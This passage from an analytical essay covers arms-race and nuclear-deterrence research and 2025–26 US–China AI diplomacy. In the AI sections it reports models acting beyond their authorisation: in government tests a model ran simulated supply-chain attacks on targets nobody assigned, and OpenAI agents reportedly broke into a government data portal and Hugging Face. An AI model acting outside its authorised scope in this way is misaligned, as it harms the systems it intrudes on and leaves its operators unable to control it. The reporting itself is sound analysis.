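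In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the matter by combining the critics' own measures of arms races with several lists of disputes. Every combination showed a statistically significant positive link between arming and war. Excluding the contested world war pairs made little difference. She also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

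| Study | Disputes | Escalated after an arms race | Escalated without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's index | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's figures differ less than their conclusions do. Disputes were about twice as likely to escalate after an arms race in Diehl's data, and about three times as likely in Sample's. But only 12 of Diehl's disputes followed an arms race, and three of those escalated. About two would have escalated if there were no relationship, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Wallace's factor of almost 20 is much higher than either Diehl's or Sample's.

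All three studies start from disputes, so they cannot easily detect deterrence. If an arms race makes two rivals so cautious that they avoid disputes, that success does not appear in the data. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm and 100 do not. The armed pairs have 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars, while the others have 50 disputes, of which 5 become wars. Disputes between armed rivals would be three times as likely to escalate, yet armed rivals would fight fewer wars.

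Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and they found no sign of deterrence. This is better evidence than the earlier counts because the study's design could have detected deterrence.

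### Expecting war can cause arming

A government that expects to fight has good reason to buy weapons first. Suppose 10 of 100 disputes will end in war however many weapons the two sides have, because neither will give up a disputed province. If the governments expect five of these wars and arm for them, while the governments in 10 of the other 90 disputes arm for unrelated reasons, then 5 of the 15 disputes with an arms race end in war, compared with 5 of the 85 without. This gap is wider than the one Sample found, even though the weapons caused none of the wars.

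Crescenzi and Diehl's *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), a reply to Sample, argued that researchers should ask not only whether arms races and war are associated, but also whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Later work on the origins of arms races adds to the concern that it is spurious. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* treats arms races as a product of uncertainty, in which states arm partly to reveal information, and finds them most likely where rivals compete over something important. Uncertainty over high stakes can also lead to war without an arms race.

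Gibler and colleagues tried to account for this with a statistical model that treats the outbreak of disputes and their escalation to war as separate processes, and they still found a link between arms races and war. But such a correction depends on accurate measures of hostility, and nobody can measure what a government privately expected.

Newer data instead suggest that higher military spending slightly lowers the risk of conflict in the long run. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, follows 161 countries over 75 years and compares each country with itself at different times. Higher spending had no significant effect on the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12% rise, the average size of a yearly change, was associated with a 2% lower risk ten years later. Countries were in conflict in 26% of the years studied, so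 this is a fall from 26% to about 25.5%. The true effect could be larger, because countries that expect war spend more, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

However, most of this effect comes from civil conflicts, and the country data show no effect on conflicts between states. Benmelech and Monteiro also find no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of states. They find a reduction only when they also count indirect conflict, such as one state supporting the other's enemies. By this broader measure, an 11% rise in the pair's joint spending is associated with a 5.3% lower risk of conflict ten years later, based on 61 conflicts.

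The paper also measures how destructive the wars were. The same 12% rise in spending went with 1.8% more battle deaths a year, but 3.4% fewer on the spender's own side. Spending therefore made war deadlier for opponents, as deterrence theory requires, but they were only slightly less likely to fight. A rise in spending went with a 3.6% lower long-run risk of conflict for democracies and a 0.84% higher risk for autocracies. Benmelech and Monteiro take this as a sign that it matters whether a state arms to deter or to attack.

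These results don't directly contradict those of Gibler and colleagues, because an arms race is a rapid build-up by two hostile states reacting to each other, and most increases in military spending don't fit that description.

### Nuclear weapons

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of states in which both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. War was much less likely when both states had them, but disputes and wars were both more likely when only one did. The paper also found support for the stability–instability paradox, the idea that states which trust each other not to start a nuclear war feel freer to fight smaller ones.

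A replication did not support the first of these findings. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) reports the earlier work implied that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) attribute this to a computational error. Using more suitable methods, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. Once the analysis accounted for earlier conflicts between the two states, nuclear pairs were also neither more nor less likely to clash at lower levels. Bell and Miller add that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, since conventional war between great powers is very costly and most nuclear states are far apart.

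"Not significantly less likely" does not mean that nuclear weapons fail to deter, because there is very little data. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, count 44 pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1954 and 2010, observed for a combined 1,115 years. If nuclear weapons had no effect and each pair fought an average of one war every 500 years, about two wars would be expected in that period, with an 11% chance of none. There was one war, the Kargil War of 1999, which India and Pakistan fought after both had tested nuclear weapons. It killed more than 1,000 people.

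The choice of comparison also matters a great deal. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale of conflict, nuclear pairs average 0.25 a year and non-nuclear pairs 0.01. But most of the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about. Nuclear pairs also differ widely from one another. Twenty-five of the 44, including Britain and France, had no conflict, while India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the group's total conflict in less than 2% of its years of data.

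To get a fairer comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control, which combines other pairs of states into an artificial pair meant to show how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons. They applied it to India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, and found that only one of the three pairs fitted the paradox.

Opinion has also shifted on what happens when only one of two states has nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs, but not more war. They think that new nuclear states widen their interests and quarrel with countries they had previously left alone, rather than relying on nuclear protection to attack stronger countries. A later re-analysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, uses different assumptions about how pairs of states vary and finds that this emboldening effect is not robust. It does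 find robust evidence that other states are less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a military dispute. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, had reached a similar result by studying international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence in these crises, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Greater caution among opponents of nuclear states is probably the best-supported finding in this literature.

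### Is there a dangerous middle?

Rauchhaus, like Bell and Miller, records only whether a state has nuclear weapons, so a country with its first few warheads counts the same as the Soviet Union with tens of thousands. Neither study can therefore test whether peace is most fragile at moderate stocks, as it can be in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model. The arms race studies measure how fast spending grows, which is a poor guide to how high it is.

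The nearest thing to evidence is Beardsley and Asal's finding that states with nuclear weapons programmes are more prone to crises. This suggests that there is a dangerous stage on the way to a large arsenal, but it may not be the stage in the model, where both sides already have weapons and fear a surprise attack. A state with a programme may not have a usable weapon yet. The crises may arise because rivals are trying to stop it from getting one, or because the state already faced threats that led it to start the programme.

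Some well-known cases fit the theory. The superpower crises over Berlin and Cuba came while the Soviet Union still had few missiles that could reach the United States, and later decades were calmer. The Kargil War came a year after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests. But Bailo and Goldsmith suspect that scholars concentrate on these two rivalries because they seem to confirm the theory. Scholars also disagree about why India kept its forces on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir during the Kargil War. Paul Kapur, quoting India's army chief, attributes this mainly to concern for world opinion, and Sumit Ganguly mainly to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

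Even if Ganguly is right, the mechanism differs from the one in the model, because the challenger acts on an opportunity rather than from fear of waiting. In Robert Powell's 2015 analysis, from which Bailo and Goldsmith take their conditions for the paradox, a challenger chooses how much conventional force to use. More force makes it more likely to win a limited war but also makes the war more likely to turn nuclear. That danger stops a strong defender such as India from using its whole army, so a weaker challenger such as Pakistan can risk a small attack.

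A proper test would count the weapons on each side that could survive a first strike and follow the same rivals as that number grew. Even this might not be conclusive, because there have been so few nuclear rivalries.

### How often fear of attack starts a war

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that began because the attacker feared it would be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. One reason he gives for the rarity of such wars is that striking first harms a state politically. In October 1973, Israel had warning of an attack by Egypt and Syria but decided not to strike first, partly to keep American support.

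*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts both kinds of war together and reaches a much higher figure. It puts 19% to 33% of 79 major wars since the time of Napoleon in this group, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. The share rose from 15–18% in the nineteenth century to 30–39% after 1945. The two lists of wars differ, but if Reiter is even roughly right about preemption, most of the wars in this group must have been preventive. Fear of a rival's future strength therefore seems to have caused many more wars than fear of an imminent attack.

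Attacks on nuclear programmes are preventive. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), studied when states attacked such programmes, or seriously considered doing so, between 1941 and 2000. Because the study includes attacks that governments considered and rejected, it captures some of the fear that a list of wars would miss. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, and if the country with the programme was highly autocratic. All three conditions held when Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A shift in power was evidently not enough by itself. Governments also worried about what a particular rival would do with the bomb, which the simplest version of the commitment problem leaves out.

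Fear of surprise attack can do serious harm even though Reiter has only three cases, since one of them was the First World War. An advantage in striking first can also contribute to wars that nobody would call preemptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short teaching text, explains that such an advantage causes war by itself only if it outweighs what the two sides would lose by fighting, which is rare, but that a smaller advantage still narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept.

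In the earlier bargaining example, state A had a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war cost each side 10, so any deal that gave A between 60 and 80 was better for both than war. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, A can expect 68 from attacking and B can expect 28, so only deals that give A between 68 and 72 are left. A small misjudgement can then prevent a deal. If B thinks A's normal chance of winning is 64%, B will concede at most 66, which A will refuse. Without the first-strike advantage, B would have conceded up to 74 and A would have accepted. A historian would attribute the resulting war to B's overconfidence, and it would not appear on Reiter's list.

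### Why arms control is rare

Fear can also prevent agreements that would have made both sides safer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman apply Fearon's puzzle about war to arming, asking why two rivals seldom agree to arm less when both could save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement needs inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating, but such inspections may also show a rival where and how to attack.

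Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement would save each state 10, and that a state gains 20 by cheating undetected but loses 30 if caught. Inspections must then catch at least 40% of cheating to deter it. If what the inspectors learn raises the rival's chance of a successful surprise attack by 4 percentage points, and the victim of such an attack would lose 200, each state's expected loss from inspections is 8. This is less than the 10 it saves, so the agreement is worth signing. If the chance rises by 8 percentage points instead, the expected loss is 16 and both states refuse. Lighter inspections would be safer but would not deter cheating, so no acceptable agreement exists, even if neither state wants to attack.

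Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these three cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries. Because the cases were not selected at random, they are better evidence that the trade-off can block agreements than of how often it does.

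Satellites eased the problem during the Cold War. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air, which Khrushchev regarded as spying. By 1972 both superpowers could count each other's missile launchers by satellite, without sending anyone to the other's bases, and they agreed to limit the launchers. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which could not be counted by satellite.

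The size of the stocks should matter too, although Coe and Vaynman's theory is not mainly about that. A state with a few hidden missiles could lose all of them once a rival knew where they were, while a state with hundreds of them on submarines could reveal a lot and still retaliate. Larger and better protected arsenals may therefore make inspection easier to accept. The superpowers first agreed to extensive inspections of each other's missile sites in 1987, when their combined arsenals were close to their peak, but Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy explains that agreement at least as well.

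The aims of an agreement can also conflict. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, lists three: making war less likely, less destructive, and cheaper to prepare for. Having fewer weapons serves the last two almost automatically, but whether it makes war less likely depends on which weapons are removed. In the worked example of Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, cutting both stocks from 20 to 10 would be enough to end a peace worth 12 per period. An agreement can avoid this by removing the weapons that most reward a first strike. The second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which was signed in 1993 but never came into force, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which are both effective in a surprise attack and tempting targets for one.

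## What AI competition between states has shown so far

The United States and China have competed over advanced AI for only a few years and have not fought a war in that time, so the record is much shorter than that of nuclear weapons. But three quantities in the models can be roughly estimated from events in 2025 and 2026: how fast the stocks are growing, how well a rival can see them, and how far apart the two countries are in capability.

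### How fast the stock is growing

OpenAI grades its models by how much harm they could do. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyberattacks as a precaution, its first launch at that level. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at "Critical", the highest level (OpenAI, 2026, *Path to Astra*). These ratings are the company's own judgements and use broad categories, so they show that the stock of dangerous capability grew, but not by how much.

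The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3%. A state that owned such a system could not fully trust it, so the system would add less than its full capability to the state's usable stock. Rivals would also have to worry about attacks that nobody had ordered.

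*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), also from the institute, estimates that the length of task models can complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research organisation METR, doubles every 4.2 months. At that pace it grows by about 40% in two months. Longer tasks do not translate directly into more damage, so this is at best a rough guide to how fast a capability stock grows.

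Even specialists struggle to measure the newest models. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied so widely that METR did not consider them robust. A foreign government knows even less, because it can usually study only what a developer releases. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI shelved the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A rival that judged the American stock of dangerous capability by public products would therefore underestimate it. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such hidden leads make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

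### How far apart the two countries are

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The estimate is an imperfect measure of the gap between the United States and China, though it is often read that way because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. It compares released models on published tests, so it leaves out whatever American companies have not released, and it is now a year old.

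If the lag stayed at three months and capability kept doubling every 4.2 months, the leader's models would always handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as the follower's models could. Both stocks would grow quickly while the balance between them stayed the same. In the models above, this kind of growth is much less dangerous than a rapid shift in the balance, though not always safe.

The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) reports that the institute expected American chips, including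 rented ones, to supply about 65% in total. If the United States cut off both the renting and the smuggling, and China found no replacement, China would have nearly 40% less advanced computing power than forecast. China's models could therefore be only months behind, but the number of copies it can run would still depend heavily on American policy.

### Intrusions with an unclear author or motive

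In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. The campaign was clearly deliberate, but any doubt was about who ran it, because the public evidence came from Anthropic.

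OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites in 2026, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Here the source was known, and the question was whether anyone had intended the intrusions. Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the article, thinks that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

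The American government publicly held the company responsible. In July, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed this on OpenAI's management and added that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. That answer may satisfy a domestic audience, but a foreign victim would still have to decide whether to believe that the company had acted without its government's knowledge.

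Accidents like these can weaken deterrence in the same way that doubt about who attacked does. If they become common, a victim may not retaliate for fear of starting a war over an accident, and a rival can then attack deliberately and claim it was an accident.

A hotline would help only if it allowed the victim to tell an accidental intrusion from a deliberate attack. An apology after the victim has discovered the intrusion proves little, because a deliberate attacker would apologise too. A warning sent before the victim notices is more convincing, because it would ruin most deliberate attacks. To make that possible, the developer would have to notice the problem quickly and tell its own government, which would then have to warn a rival.

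### The September agreement

The two governments took up this problem in September 2026. After talks with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent said they had agreed to a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency hotline. Bessent wanted it to cover AI agents that get out of control and attacks by non-state groups, now財經 reports. China's commerce ministry described the first dialogue as part of the existing trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

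Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the plan at their Washington summit a few days later. The Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits that would next meet in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that name. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

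The governments differed more over what the dialogue should lead to. A Chinese spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss rules that could apply worldwide, as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports. Trump, by contrast, opposes any global regulation that would hold the technology back, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

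Bessent described a narrower purpose on 10 November, saying the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), which reported both remarks. Comparing test methods could bring the two sides' views of the risks closer together. It would not require either side to slow down, and neither government has promised to.

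A week before the officials' next session was due, the public did not know what would count as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash. Neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whether a warning would arrive in time and be believed depends on those details.

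### What November produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The narrower version would allow a commander to approve an operation once and leave the individual strikes to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American administration had not explained which version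 it meant.

China's account was more cautious. Its foreign ministry said the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding Bessent described. By the end of November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

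A promise that nobody can check may still have some value here, because neither government has much reason to want a machine to start a war. But the pressure to act quickly makes such a promise harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents. If human approval takes time and acting first brings an advantage, each side will want to keep humans involved only as long as it expects the other to do so. This situation is a stag hunt, and an oral promise with two different wordings does little to reduce each side's doubt about what the other will do.

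*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed a second session of the officials' AI dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade talks. The leaders discussed AI in November as planned, but by early December no public report had confirmed that the officials' session took place, and neither government had published any results. There is also no public evidence that the incident channel is working.

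### Controls on chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met.

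In Bessent's view, the understanding about human control had nothing to do with competition, and keeping American AI companies ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American policy tries to preserve that lead without cutting China off from American chips completely. China can buy the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, with a licence, although The Straits Times quotes Bessent as saying that it has ordered few. Trump has suggested that China might get Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when better ones exist.

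Export controls have much the same purpose as a preventive attack, but they destroy nothing, leave the rival time to respond, and do not count as sabotage. They still test the other part of cooperation, which is keeping agreements. China's commerce ministry said that the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders. Such disputes are likely when the understandings are vague or unpublished.

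China's first response was restrained. It threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended a pause in its own curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. The Straits Times reports that Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that it still had many options. This is some evidence against the view that a state falling behind will soon lash out. But China may not believe it faces a decisive defeat, and it may be waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rules. As Pruet and colleagues argue, a state is less likely to act early if it thinks it has time.

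That restraint may not last. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an investors' page, reports that at the end of November China announced export controls on some walking and wheeled-legged robots and their key components. Citing Reuters, it adds that planned limits on selected AI products may follow. The US Congress was considering bills that would ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and require exporters to verify where advanced chips end up.

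### What else changed at the same time

The table lists the growth of AI capability alongside the other 2026 events that could explain why the two governments began cooperating on AI.

| 2026 | AI capability and incidents | US–China cooperation | Trade and domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | | Summit in Beijing | New board to manage trade |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | | |
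| September | OpenAI places Astra at "Critical" | First AI dialogue; agreement on an incident channel | Trade truce extended to 10 January 2027 |
| November | | Oral understanding on military AI; talks on safety at sea | Republican losses in the midterm elections; new chip rules; China extends its minerals pause |
| December | | Fourth summit planned, in Miami | New American tariffs under consideration |

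Capability and cooperation rose together, as deterrence theory would predict. But the AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, trade officials led it, and both governments wanted to avoid another trade war. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that in November the two armed forces were also discussing safety at sea and in the air, which suggests that relations were improving generally, not only on AI.

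Domestic politics gave both leaders reasons to keep relations calm or to disrupt them. Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027, which gives him a reason to keep relations stable. Trump's party had lost ground in the midterm elections, and spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, which China called groundless, strengthened those in Washington who wanted tougher controls. American politics may therefore explain the timing of the chip rules as much as any change in China's capability does.

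The AI incidents are harder to separate from the growth in capability. More capable agents can break into more places, so the incidents may be one way a growing stock leads governments to talk. But a badly run test can cause an incident at almost any level of capability. Bessent mentioned runaway agents when he explained the hotline, so the incidents probably influenced the agenda, but the talks might have started without them.

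US confidence in its lead may also matter more than the size of either country's stock of dangerous AI capability. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in an American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. If Chan is right, cooperation could fade as China catches up, even if both sides' AI becomes more dangerous. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

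A single case like this should change one's mind only a little. Suppose that AI talks had a 90% chance of starting if fear of growing capability mattered to governments, and a 60% chance if only trade and politics did. Somebody who thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of the first from 50% to 60%. The talks are also a small part of cooperation as this reference defines it. The United States and China were not openly attacking each other's AI programmes before the talks, so the absence of open attacks since then is little evidence of what the talks achieved.

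The expiry of the trade truce on 10 January 2027 could provide better evidence. If trade relations broke down but the two governments kept working on the incident channel, that would suggest they value the channel for its own sake. If that work stopped too, the AI dialogue would look more like a by-product of the trade talks.

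## Which assumptions about weapons hold for AI capabilities

The record of AI competition is too short to show whether larger stocks make peace safer, so forecasts have to rely on theory. The most specific prediction comes from Chassang and Padro i Miquel, in whose model peace can be most fragile when weapons stocks are moderate and safest when they are very large. They had guns and nuclear warheads in mind, and AI differs from both in ways that could raise or lower the cooperation threshold, the smallest benefit per period at which peace can last.

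| What the model assumes | How AI differs | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can count the stocks | Much of the stock is invisible, sometimes even to its owner | Raises it if stocks are small; may lower it if they are moderate |
| Striking first pays | Probably true of cyberattacks, but defence may catch up | Raises it at first, then may lower it |
| Damage levels off | The ceiling is unknown, and the prize may keep growing | Raises it if the prize grows faster than the damage |
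| The victim can retaliate | AI might help an attacker find nuclear forces | Raises it |
| Nobody can copy or steal the stock | A copy works as well as the original | Depends on the size of the stocks |
| Weapons have no peaceful use | The same systems serve the civilian economy | Makes peace worth more if war would end the benefits |
| The state controls its arsenal | Companies own the systems, which may act without orders | Raises it, unless war is at least as accident-prone as peace |

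### Counting the stock

In the model, each side knows both stocks and can work out how damaging a war would be. Governments can do this roughly for missiles. Sarah Kreps, in her essay for Perry World House, points out that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because progress is embedded in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, quotes Carlos Perez of the company TrustedSec as saying that China also runs models it has not made public. According to the same article, armed forces need years to turn a new model into a battlefield advantage. A government may therefore misjudge its own usable stock as well as its rival's.

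Suppose that in the running example the two sides know their stocks are equal but are unsure what their systems could do in a war. If each has a stock of 2 but thinks 7 equally likely, the threshold rises from 10.1 to 13.5, the average of the thresholds for the two stocks. A peace worth 12 then fails, although it would hold if both sides knew their stocks were 2. If each has 7 but thinks 20 equally likely, the threshold falls from 16.8 to 8.9 and the same peace holds. Exaggerated beliefs about what AI can do could therefore either endanger peace or protect it.

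### Striking first, and the balance of offence and defence

Striking first is plausibly an advantage in cyberattacks. Many cyberattacks exploit zero-days, software flaws that the victim does not know about. Once the victim notices an attack, it can start looking for the flaw and fixing it, so the first attack is likely to be the most effective.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish this advantage from the offence–defence balance, meaning how much an attacker's spending achieves against a given amount of spending on defence. They find that the balance can reverse when both sides spend more.

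In their model of zero-days, a defender's software contains *N* flaws. The attacker and the defender search for flaws independently, and the number each finds grows in proportion to its effort until it has found them all. If the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

flaws that it can exploit, because the defender will have found and closed the rest. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, 9 again if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until they have found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

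Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground wars. A small army leaves gaps that an attacker can break through, while a large one can cover the whole front. A wall along an entire border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. Germany got around France's Maginot Line in 1940 because the line did not extend along the Belgian border.

If AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding software flaws, the effect is the same as if both had increased their effort, which would help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider that automated tools might all find the same flaws, which would help defenders from the start. They call the short-term effect ambiguous. Defenders would gain later only if they find flaws faster than new software introduces them and repair each flaw on every machine that matters. The model assumes that these repairs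 happen.

Even if defence eventually prevails over attack, peace would be less safe than it is at the nuclear end of the weapons model. Large stocks are safe there because retaliation would be ruinous, and in the running example the threshold tends towards −10. Defences good enough to make an attack harmless would make retaliation harmless too. If surprise still helped the attacker win the prize, the threshold would return to 10, its level when neither side had weapons. If surprise no longer mattered, the threshold would be 5. A peace worth 12 would survive in both cases, but by a much smaller margin.

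*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models states that choose how much to arm, and also finds that they fare worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage. They then have to arm heavily to deter attacks and still sometimes fight large wars. States fare best when defence is much easier than attack. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. A gradual shift towards offence could therefore do most harm partway through.

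### Damage, and the size of the prize

Very large stocks are safe in the model only if damage eventually levels off, and nobody knows whether damage from AI does. An attack on a power grid can do no more than shut it down, but more capable systems may find new kinds of target.

The ceiling must also be high compared with what the winner gains. A decisive strategic advantage would be worth far more than a disputed province. With the multipliers used in the running example, the threshold at very large stocks tends towards

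0.1 × (*m* − 200),

where *m* is the prize and 200 is the most damage a war can do to one side. With a prize of 100, this is −10. With a prize of 400, it is 20. Once the prize is above 320, a peace worth 12 fails at every stock, however large. Growing AI capability could therefore remove the safe end of the curve even if the damage from a war did level off.

### Whether retaliation stays secure

The major rivals in AI already have nuclear weapons, so they do not need AI to deter each other. The researcher Sam Winter-Levy said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a state with a large AI lead will probably be unable to dominate its nuclear-armed rivals completely as long as nuclear deterrence lasts. If AI undermined that deterrence, the leading state could threaten and coerce them in ways no state can today.

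Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy its silos, mobile launchers and submarines before they fire, and intercept any missiles that survive. Pimpale thinks this has been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the nuclear power can add missiles for a tenth of what the attacker must spend to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for each missile, the attacker would have the cost advantage instead.

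Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to spot submarines by their surface wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's spending figures for two rocket companies support less than a tenfold saving. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and similar expenses make up another 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by about half at one company and 70% at the other. A tenfold saving would also require the remaining costs, which include materials, welding and assembly, to fall by about 70–80%. Pimpale thinks components could also become much cheaper, citing a $100,000 satellite sensor that may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

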